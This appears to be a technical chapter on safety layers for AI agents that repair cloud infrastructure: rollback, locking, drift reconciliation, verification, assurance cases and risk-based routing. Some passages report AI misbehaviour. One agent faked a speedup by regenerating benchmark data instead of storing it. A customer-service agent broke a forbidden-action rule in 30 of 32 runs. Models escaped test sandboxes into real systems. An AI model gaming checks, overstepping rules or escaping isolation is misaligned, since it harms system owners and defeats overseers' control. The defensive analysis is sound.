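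Agents leave a longer gap between checking and acting than ordinary programs do. A model reasons for seconds or minutes, while its tool calls take milliseconds (Yang, Li and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested agents on office and banking tasks in which something could change between a check and the action that relied on it. Combining reworded prompts, monitoring for changes and merged tool calls reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). A conditional write, which Kubernetes supports, gives stronger protection because the control plane applies the change only if the resource still has the version number that the agent read.

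A change can also stop halfway. If the connection drops after the executor requests a snapshot, the executor gets an error, but the provider may already have started the snapshot. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) warns that a request may have taken effect even if it returned an error. Repeating a request to set a disk's size to 500 GB is harmless, but repeating a request to add 100 GB can enlarge the disk twice. A unique request number lets the provider recognise a repeat if it keeps a record of these numbers. Otherwise, the executor should check the actual state before trying again.

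Even when the facts are current and the request completes, the change can have effects that the checks didn't cover, such as overloading the database when checkout reopens.

### Carrying out the firewall repair

The executor can limit the damage from such surprises by making the change in stages.

| Step | What the executor does | Problem it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck | Confirms that the rule is still missing and the server group is the same | Someone has changed the system since the approval |
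| Lock | Reserves the firewall for this change | Another agent edits the same rules |
| Snapshot | Saves the current rules | A later undo has nothing to restore |
| Small share | Lets one application server connect | The database struggles under the returning traffic |
| Compare | Measures errors and delays on that server | The diagnosis was wrong |
| Widen or undo | Admits more servers, or restores the saved rules | The problem appears only at higher load |
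| Verify | Restarts a server, tests access from outside and removes the temporary rules | The repair is fragile or incomplete |

Engineers call the small share a canary. It needs enough traffic to give a reliable result. Suppose 1% of checkout requests normally fail and a bad configuration change raises this to 3%. Over 100 requests, the changed server would produce about three failures instead of one, but a healthy server has three or more about 8% of the time. Over 1,000 requests, the expected counts are 30 and 10, which are easy to tell apart. At ten requests a minute, however, 1,000 requests take an hour and 40 minutes. Testing an outage repair takes far fewer requests, because a successful repair cuts the failure rate from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

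Some changes can't be tested on a small part of the system first. The shop can't delete a tenth of a volume as a trial, but it can make the volume inaccessible for a month before deleting it. A canary also misses slow damage, such as a memory leak that takes two days to crash a server.

The last step is easy to skip because the alarm has already cleared. In InfraBench, agents did worse on durability checks than on functional ones, and worse still on cleanup.

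### STRATUS and transactional no-regression

*Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory. STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the specialist repair agent tested in SREGym, is built around rollback. It divides the work among four agents, for detection, diagnosis, mitigation and undo, and a state machine written in ordinary code determines which agent runs next. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read. The mitigation agent makes changes, and if those changes make things worse, the undo agent reverses them.

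"Worse" has a numerical definition. The severity μ of a state s is a weighted sum of the active alerts, the broken service targets and the unhealthy machines:

```
μ(s) = w1 × alerts + w2 × broken targets + w3 × unhealthy machines
μ(total crash) = infinity

Keep the changes if μ(after) ≤ μ(before); otherwise undo them all.
```

The mitigation agent works in transactions, each a sequence of at most 20 commands. In each one, it records the state, runs the commands and applies the rule above. Chen and colleagues call the resulting guarantee transactional no-regression. If the severity was b when the detection agent found the failure, then μ(s) ≤ b for every state s between transactions.

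The proof takes each step in turn. Reading changes nothing, a transaction that the agent keeps has not raised the severity, and an undone transaction returns the system to its earlier state. The proof assumes that only one agent writes at a time and that undo restores the recorded state exactly. It also assumes the limit on commands, which keeps each transaction short.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent stops a service, installs a faulty version and starts it again. The severity rises from 15 to 24 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15. The guarantee excludes the two higher values because they occur inside the transaction, but customers are still affected by both. The guarantee also assumes that the system changes only when an agent writes to it. In a live cloud, traffic can rise or a second machine can fail while the agent is only reading, pushing the severity above b whatever the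 agent does.

The guarantee also covers only what the severity measure captures. If the shop's agent opened the database to the whole internet, checkout would recover, the severity would fall, and STRATUS would keep the change. The rule would also accept deleting the archive of old orders, because that would leave the severity the same. The archive therefore depends on the requirement that every action has an undo.

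STRATUS enforces that requirement by refusing destructive commands or replacing them, for example by moving a file to a backup volume when the agent asks to delete it. It records each of the agent's actions with the resource's earlier state and undoes them in reverse order. This works well for Kubernetes settings because Kubernetes returns the system to whatever state the old settings declare. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is harder for application data and for effects on outside systems, and that their filter may miss some destructive commands.

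They tested STRATUS on the repair problems in two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. The table shows the results with GPT-4o.

| Version | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| STRATUS, retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |

STRATUS solved 1.5 times as many problems as the best earlier agent on AIOpsLab and 5.4 times as many on ITBench. It also beat the earlier agents by a factor of at least 1.5 with two weaker models. But it was slower on AIOpsLab, averaging 812 seconds to the best earlier agent's 223. A repair of that length would use about a quarter of the 53 minutes of outage that a 99.99% availability target allows in a year.

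Removing undo from STRATUS had mixed effects. On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved nine problems with undo and only three without it, which suggests that failed repairs left the system harder to fix. On ITBench, where few of the agent's actions did lasting damage, undo made no difference. Eight of the ITBench problems went away when the agent restarted the affected programs, because the injected faults did not survive a restart. Those eight problems make STRATUS look more capable than it is, since restarting a program would not fix a wrong setting or a failing disk in a real system.

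Clark and colleagues credit undo and retry for STRATUS's high repair rate in SREGym. But that rate fell from 78.5% to 61.1% when there were unrelated disturbances, while Claude Code, using the same model, stayed at about 76%. One possible reason is that STRATUS undoes a good repair when a temporary disturbance raises the measured severity just as the repair finishes.

### What can be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for restoring a state exactly. The system must have a complete record of the earlier state. The agent must be able to write that state back without outside help. No outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. A log of a volume's deletion meets none of these requirements, because it records that the volume existed but not what was on it.

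Many actions fall between fully reversible and irreversible, and preparation can move some of them.

| Action | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Add a rule for the application servers | Reversible if the old rules are known | Reversible, using saved rules |
| Restart an application server | Reversible at a cost, because customers lose their sessions | Nearly free if customers move to other servers first |
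| Delete a volume | Irreversible | Reversible during a deletion delay, or from a backup that may lack recent data |
| Email every customer | Irreversible | Reversible while the message waits in a queue |
| Leak a password | Irreversible, though a new password limits the harm | No change |
| Leak customer records | Irreversible | No change |

Delayed deletion helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. The 48-hour delay that Railway added after the PocketOS incident would suit a production database, because customers would complain within minutes of losing it. It would not save the shop's archive, which nobody will miss until the next tax audit, so the archive still needs a lasting backup out of the agent's reach. Restoring a separate backup made last night also loses every order placed since then.

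Sorting tools into such classes takes a lot of judgement. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools on a five-level scale, and put 115 of the 203 tools that do more than read into the most severe class. When Sufi later reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were more severe than the draft's. Much of the disagreement was over whether an outsider might see the change and who could reverse it. Their classifier treats any tool it does not recognise as irreversible, a sensible default for a guardrail.

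Rollback can fail too, since it also needs permissions and working connections. An executor that loses access halfway through a change can't reverse the first half. Teams should therefore test rollback steps before an incident and check that they don't depend on the service the agent is repairing.

### Several agents at once

STRATUS avoids conflicts by letting one agent write at a time, which would be slow for a company with hundreds of agents.

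*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that occurred when two agents worked in parallel on a live Kubernetes cluster. A faulty update had given three services the wrong software version. Agent A listed the affected services and began repairing them while agent B prepared a canary for one of them. B read that service's version 4.5 seconds into the run and copied it into the canary, which it created at 6.1 seconds. A repaired the three services at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty version. No alarm went off because the canary would receive no traffic until the next release.

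If A had repeated its search for affected services immediately before the repair, it would have found the canary. A proposal therefore needs to state the search that produced its list of targets, so that the executor can repeat it. Locking each resource during a write would not have helped, because the agents wrote to different resources. Rechecking B's facts just before B acted would not have helped either, because the faulty version was still the current one.

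Databases have long handled such conflicts in two ways. A program can lock everything it reads or writes until it has finished, or it can work without locks and restart if something it read has changed. Lyu and colleagues found that neither suits agents. They tested both on ten tasks designed to cause conflicts. Compared with running the agents one after another, locking was only 4% faster, while restarting was 7% slower and used 83% more tokens. Locking also led to 0.81 deadlocks per trial, in which agents wait for each other indefinitely. With no coordination, only 13% of trials succeeded.

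Their own system, CoAgent, fixes an order for the agents at the start. If an earlier agent changes something that a later one has read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which decides whether to adjust its work. Before acting, each tool saves what it needs to undo its action, so CoAgent can reverse changes that happened in the wrong order. Irreversible actions wait until all earlier agents have finished. CoAgent's correctness was within 5% of that achieved by running the agents one at a time, and it was 1.4 times as fast.

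CoAgent's guarantee assumes that agents judge the notifications correctly, but a cheap model misjudged their relevance in 5% of trials. That error rate may be acceptable for a canary's version but not for the last copy of the order history. Typed proposals let the shop use locks without most of the delay, because the model reasons before the executor takes the lock. The executor then holds the lock only during the recheck and the change, which takes seconds for a deletion but perhaps an hour for a staged rollout.

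Locks usually expire so that a crashed program doesn't hold one forever. But a slow program may continue after its lock has expired, much as the slow DynamoDB worker continued with an old plan. One solution is to number the locks and have the resource reject any write that carries an old number.

Undo also becomes riskier because it can erase other people's changes. Suppose the agent saves the firewall's rules at 2:00 and adds one, and an engineer blocks an attacker's address at 2:05. If the agent restores its saved copy at 2:10, it removes the block and the attacker can get back in. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem with files and databases. In one test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had added, and the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. The executor should restore a saved state only if nothing has changed since the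 agent's own edit. Otherwise it should remove just the agent's rule, or ask a person if the two changes overlap.

### Keeping the infrastructure code in step

Engineers often make emergency changes directly through the control plane because it is faster than editing configuration files, but these changes can disappear later. If the shop declares its firewall in Terraform and the file lacks the new rule, the next Terraform run may remove the rule and stop checkout again.

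*Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) presents NSync, a system that addresses this problem by updating the Terraform files to match the actual state of the cloud. NSync starts from the provider's audit log, which records changes however people make them. Code removes the requests that only read data, and a language model labels the rest as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching a resource. Fixed rules then remove changes that didn't last, such as the creation of a server that someone later deleted. An agent edits the files and checks them against the cloud using a report that lists only the remaining differences. It also reviews its own edits and keeps notes for later repairs of the same project.

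The researchers created 372 cases of drift in five Terraform projects with 47 to 1,930 resources. They made each case from a modified Terraform file, so they had a correct answer to compare with. Both NSync and a general agent with ordinary file and command tools used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Measure | General agent | NSync |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 49% | 80% |
| At least one of three attempts correct | 71% | 97% |
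| Average tokens per case | 690,000 | 470,000 |

The 80% matters more to the shop than the 97%, because the shop would have no answer key to show which of three attempts was right. Much of the gain came from the report of differences. Without it, NSync's three-attempt score on one project fell from 98% to 60%. The general agent used Terraform's plan, which is based on the outdated file and would reverse the emergency change. The agent sometimes concluded from this plan that applying the old file would fix the drift.

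Sometimes Terraform should undo a manual change. If the shop's engineer had deleted the firewall rule in the web console, the Terraform file would still contain it, and running Terraform would bring checkout back. NSync is designed to keep every change, so it would remove the rule from the file, and Terraform would no longer restore it. Yang, Guan and colleagues leave the task of telling wanted drift from unwanted drift to future work. Until NSync can do this, the shop should treat its edits as proposals, with the same policy checks and review as any other firewall change.

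### Checking a system with unreliable tools

The tools used for the final checks can also be wrong. An empty error log may mean that checkout is healthy or that the log collector has crashed. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by requiring evidence from different tools. A verifier agent picks a property to check, such as whether a server is reachable. A second agent chooses a way to test it, runs the test and records the result. The verifier may reach a conclusion only after K different tests of the same property.

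The researchers compared RIVA with a single agent on AIOpsLab tasks, using the open model gpt-oss-120b. In some runs, they made one of the monitoring tools return nothing without reporting an error.

| System | All tools working | Log tool broken | Metrics tool broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one test per property | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two tests | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
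| RIVA, three tests | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a broken tool, RIVA's average rose to 50.0%, compared with 27.3% for the single agent. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of RIVA's advantage with working tools to the division of labour between two agents. However, RIVA with one test has the same two agents and did no better than the single agent, so the advantage seems to come from the second test. Broken tools barely affected the single agent's average, and RIVA scored higher with them than without, so the experiment is weaker evidence about broken tools than its headline result suggests. The tasks involved detecting, locating and explaining faults, and did not directly test whether a system matched its Terraform files.

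Two tests are most useful when they can't fail for the same reason. For the firewall, the executor could read the rule from the control plane and then open a connection from an application server. It should also try to connect from outside the private network, and the firewall should block that attempt. Two queries to the same monitoring database would be much less useful, because one fault could corrupt both results.

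RIVA scored zero with three tests because AIOpsLab didn't have three different ways to check a property, so the agents kept looking until they ran out of steps. An executor that can't find enough ways to check a property should mark the property as unverified and call an engineer while it can still undo the change.

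## Combining the layers into an assurance argument

Each check, from permissions to drift detection, stops some harmful changes and lets others through. The table shows every check's verdict on the agent's first firewall proposal, which would open the orders database's port to every address. A proposal normally stops at the first layer that rejects it, so each verdict shows what that layer would decide if the earlier ones had failed.

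| Layer | What it sees | Verdict | What it guarantees | Assumption | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The identity behind the request | Allow, because firewall repair is the agent's job | The agent changes only resources on its list | The agent can't reach another credential | A harmful value in a permitted request |
| Typed proposal | The proposal's fields | Accept, because "all addresses" is a valid range | Every field has a valid type and the target exists | The inventory is current | A valid but dangerous value |
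| Policy engine | The fields and facts from the inventory | Deny, because the source is not an approved server group | No request runs without a matching permit | Every change passes through the engine | An approved group that contains the wrong server |
| Solver | All the firewall rules, as a formula | Block, with an outside address as an example | No packet from outside the private network reaches the port | The formula matches the network | A relay server that forwards outside traffic |
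| Model reviewers | The proposal, the logs and part of the system's state | Probably reject | Only a measured miss rate | New cases resemble the test cases | A hazard that all the models misread |
| Human approver | The action and its consequence | Probably reject | A named person accepted the change | The screen is accurate and the person reads it | A hazard the screen leaves out |
| Executor | The live system before, during and after the change | Undo, because an outside connection succeeds | The old rules return if a test fails | The tests work and the saved rules are intact | Data copied before the undo |
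| Drift check | The declared and actual rules | Report a difference | An undeclared change shows up at the next check | The records are complete | A dangerous rule that the files also declare |

The corrected rule, which admits only the application servers, would pass every layer. But the layers are not fully independent, because several rely on the same inventory. If the inventory wrongly lists a public relay server as an application server, the policy engine, the solver, the reviewers and the approver would all accept a rule that admits it. The executor's connection test would catch the mistake only if it also tried to connect through the relay.

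The layers also have to judge the same change. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) combines the signed votes of a review panel into a certificate that also records the policy version and expires after a short time. If the security team suspends that type of change after approval, the executor refuses the certificate. It also refuses high-risk changes when it can't check whether a certificate is still valid.

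### Whether three layers are necessary

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that a company needs at least three of these layers. The first compares the plan with the user's intent and with policy. The second checks that the system was certified for the current conditions. The third monitors the action as it happens. "Assume-guarantee" means that each layer's guarantee depends on a stated assumption, and that one layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

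Their example is a robot in a care home. The first layer rejects a plan to enter rooms during rest hours, the second blocks a room where a clinical procedure is under way, and the third limits the force of the robot's arm. With illustrative numbers, the probability of a safe run is:

```
P(safe) = P(plan acceptable)
          × P(conditions valid, given an acceptable plan)
          × P(execution safe, given both)
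        = 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857
```

This equation holds for any three events, whether or not they depend on each other. Because each layer deals with a different hazard, none of them backs up another, and a failure in any one makes the run unsafe. Another of the paper's formulas is meant to give a lower bound on safety, but it actually gives an upper bound because it omits the case where all three layers fail together. In the paper's example, it gives 0.830, while the exact value from the same inputs is 0.826.

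The proof that three layers are necessary assumes that the policy check must finish before the agent observes the world, that the check of conditions must use those observations, and that the last check must use the action as it unfolds. These premises already require three stages. Bensalem and colleagues count a single program that performs the checks in sequence as three layers with hidden boundaries, so no working design could be a counterexample.

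The first requirement is also too strict for cloud operations. It is meant to ensure that irreversible actions are authorised before they happen, but reading an inventory is not irreversible. The shop's deletion rule depends on whether a backup exists, and the executor can check the policy and the live state together just before deleting. The third layer adds little in that case because the deletion takes effect at once.

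The argument establishes that a check made before a change can't cover facts that arise only during the change, which is a good reason to recheck the live state and roll changes out in stages. The argument doesn't show how many layers a cloud system needs, and the paper reports no experiments.

### An argument that the database stays private

An assurance argument states a claim, divides it into sub-claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions for each. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the main claim should specify the system's version, its tools and the conditions it works in. "The agent never exposes the orders database to the internet" is too loose by that standard. A narrower claim is "While the current executor is in use, no change by the agent lets a computer outside the private network connect to the orders database."

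| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can change network access only through the executor | A list of every identity that can change firewalls, routes or gateways | No other identity within the agent's reach gains these permissions |
| The executor applies a network change only if the solver proves that no violation is possible | Code review, and tests with dangerous proposals and solver timeouts | The executor and solver are the versions tested |
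| The formula covers every path to the database | Connection tests over IPv4 and IPv6, and a review of relay servers | Nobody adds a gateway, a relay or a copy of the database |
| The network stays the same between the proof and the change | Tests in which a second program edits the rules in between | Every program that edits the rules uses the lock |
| The agent can't alter the policy, the formula or the inventory | The permissions on each of them | These permissions stay the same |

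Tests of the executor should confirm that a rejection prevents the change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes a gate that controls execution from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the change. The shop could also remove the database's old public address, so that one bad firewall rule alone would no longer expose the database.

In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) tested this kind of reasoning on 456 recorded runs of a telecom customer-service agent. One rule forbade the agent to restore a phone line after the customer's record showed the contract had ended. The agent broke the rule in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied, and the benchmark scored 22 of those 30 runs as successes. A gate written in ordinary code rejected all 30 tool calls when Huang replayed them.

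Huang treats the rule as guaranteed for a system with the gate, provided that every relevant call goes through the gate and the state it checks is the state when the call executes. The guarantee does not apply to the original system. It also does not cover "never restore a line whose contract has really ended", because the gate checks only the record. The shop's solver has the same limitation, so the third sub-claim needs connection tests as well as a proof.

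The argument must be kept up to date because an agent's model, tools and surroundings may change every week. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system that people change deliberately. For an agent, each assumption therefore needs a person responsible for it and an alert for when it may no longer hold. If a new gateway appears, the shop could withdraw the agent's permission to change the network until someone has reviewed the third sub-claim. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that most research on monitoring specifies local safeguards without connecting them to requirements and audit evidence in this way.

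### What a proof leaves open

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains why even a complete proof would leave two gaps in the assurance argument. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down. The model gap is the difference between the real environment and the description of it that the checks use. A sound proof can close a third gap, which arises when a check accepts something that breaks the written requirements under the described conditions.

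In one of their cases, an agent had to speed up a program that stores and retrieves data. The agent reported about six times the throughput, and its program passed every correctness test without storing the data. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program regenerated them on request. Nobody had written down that the program must keep whatever a customer gives it (a requirement gap), and real data, unlike the benchmark's values, is not predictable (a model gap).

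The shop's argument has both gaps. Its claim covers only connections to the database, so an agent could copy the customer records to a public storage bucket without violating it. A relay server missing from the formula would be a model gap. Krentsel and colleagues argue that, in general, nobody can certify that these gaps are closed in an open, changing system, because reasoning within a model can't reveal what the model omits. They make an exception for tightly bounded problems, such as proving that an 8-bit adder gives the right sum for every input.

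Two incidents in their paper show that a test environment assumed to be isolated may not be. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment through an unknown flaw and compromised production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which Claude models had reached real organisations' systems through a misconfigured environment. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access. The first sub-claim in the shop's argument rests on a similar assumption of isolation, so the shop should test that assumption regularly.

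Krentsel and colleagues expect little help from extra reviewers who work from the same documents, and recommend learning from deployment instead. After a failure, the team preserves the evidence and decides whether the fault was in the code, the requirements, the model or the check. It then corrects the fault, reruns the checks and releases the change gradually.

Their argument is supported by examples rather than a measured comparison of methods. It also poses a problem when harm is irreversible, because deployment may reveal an exposed database only after a stranger has copied it. The shop can get some of this evidence earlier by testing connections from outside, but only for the paths it tests.

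### Why fast repair needs statistics

The claim that the agent restores service quickly needs a different kind of evidence. As Huang notes, a gate can refuse a call but can't make one happen. The agent might also misdiagnose the fault, or the cloud provider might take an hour to supply a new server. So the shop can only claim a rate, such as restoring checkout within ten minutes in at least 95% of incidents.

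To support that claim at 95% confidence, the agent would have to succeed in 59 independent incidents in a row, or in 92 of 93. At one incident a week, even 59 would take more than a year, and the agent's model would probably change in the meantime. Staging incidents would be faster, but would only test the agent on faults that somebody thought to stage.

Evidence for one claim does not support the other, because opening the database to everyone would restore checkout quickly, and blocking every change would keep the database private. The shop therefore has to report false blocks and repair times alongside its safety argument.

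### How much risk remains

For hazards that no proof covers, the organization has to estimate how many unsafe changes get through. Suppose that 1% of proposals are unsafe and the first layer misses 10% of those. The estimate then depends on how many of the first layer's misses the second layer also misses. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Per 100,000 proposals | Second layer misses 5% of what the first missed | Second layer misses half of what the first missed |
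|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unsafe proposals that pass the first layer | 100 | 100 |
| Unsafe proposals that pass both | 5 | 50 |
| Chance of at least one in a year of 10,000 proposals | 39% | 99% |

Even five in 100,000 is 50 times the one-in-a-million rate that would keep the yearly chance of harm at 1%. The columns differ only because of shared mistakes, such as model reviewers misreading the same name. Testing the second layer on ordinary unsafe proposals would not reveal these mistakes. Testers need proposals that the first layer has already missed, and the second layer would have to catch 59 out of 59 to show a miss rate below 5%. Collecting those 59 would take about 590 unsafe proposals.

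Checks can also agree because they learned from the same data, in which case their agreement is not independent confirmation. Huang trained a warning system on the telecom benchmark's own scores. It flagged 161 of the 231 runs that the benchmark had marked as failures, compared with 93 expected by chance. But it flagged none of the 30 forbidden restorations, because the scores it was trained on did not account for the rule against them.

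An error in a solver's formula can affect many proofs at once, so the solver's remaining risk does not behave like a miss rate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the shop's formula omits a relay server. If it does, every proof that outsiders can't reach the database may be wrong until someone finds the relay, however many changes the solver has checked. Looking for such omissions will reduce the risk more than adding a second solver that uses the same formula.

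### Time, cost and routing by risk

In *ARACDE* (2026), which adds Cedar policies to existing databases, evaluating the policies took about 0.5 milliseconds with one policy and 1.6 milliseconds with ten or more. Checks that involve a cloud service or an audit record can take longer. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) measured a median of 53 milliseconds for authorisation through a cloud service, excluding the caller's own network delay. In *CATP* (2026), a local check that also wrote a tamper-evident audit record to disk added about 85 milliseconds.

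*Neha Rungta's 2022 CAV keynote*, from Amazon Science, reports that Amazon's policy solver takes from a couple of hundred milliseconds to tens of seconds, so a latency budget needs a time limit on the solver. For model review, *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* reports a median of 185 milliseconds, but high-risk changes took about four seconds in He and Yu's test of Semantic Quorum Assurance. The four-second figure is safer for planning. Human approval takes minutes, and He and Yu assume that the slowest 1% of approvals take two hours.

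The shop can keep most changes fast by sending only risky ones through the slow checks. The next table uses these orders of magnitude and invented numbers of changes, and assumes a reviewer spends three minutes on each approval at $60 an hour.

| Type of change | Number a year | Checks | Typical delay | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, such as restarting one server | 9,000 | Rules and audit record | 0.1 seconds | Almost nothing |
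| Network or permissions | 900 | The same, plus a solver | 0.4 seconds | Almost nothing |
| Unusual or poorly documented | 70 | The same, plus a panel of models | 4.5 seconds | $0.08 |
| Irreversible | 30 | The same, plus a person | 12 minutes | $3.08 |

The average delay is 2.3 seconds, and the checks cost about $98 a year. If every change went through every check, the average delay would be 12 minutes and the yearly cost about $30,800. The 30 human approvals account for 93% of the total delay. With these typical times, 99% of changes get a verdict within two seconds, which just meets the shop's example target, but a few slow solver calls would make the shop miss it. Routine changes get fewer checks, so more mistakes pass, but those mistakes are mild enough for an error budget to cover.

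The assurance argument depends on sending each change to the right checks. He and Yu tested their router on 500 invented changes, with simulated cloud services on a single workstation. It chose the same checks as human experts in 96.8% of cases and reduced human approvals by 68.2%, but 0.4% of admissions were unsafe. They don't report how many routing errors sent a risky change to a lighter check. If the 3.2% routing error rate applied to the shop's 30 irreversible changes a year, about one a year would go to the wrong checks.

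The router's formula makes such errors more likely because it adds weighted risk scores, which lets a small blast radius offset irreversibility. The shop can avoid this with a fixed list of irreversible operations that go to a person whatever their score. The proposal to delete the old orders would then reach someone who could ask the finance department about them.
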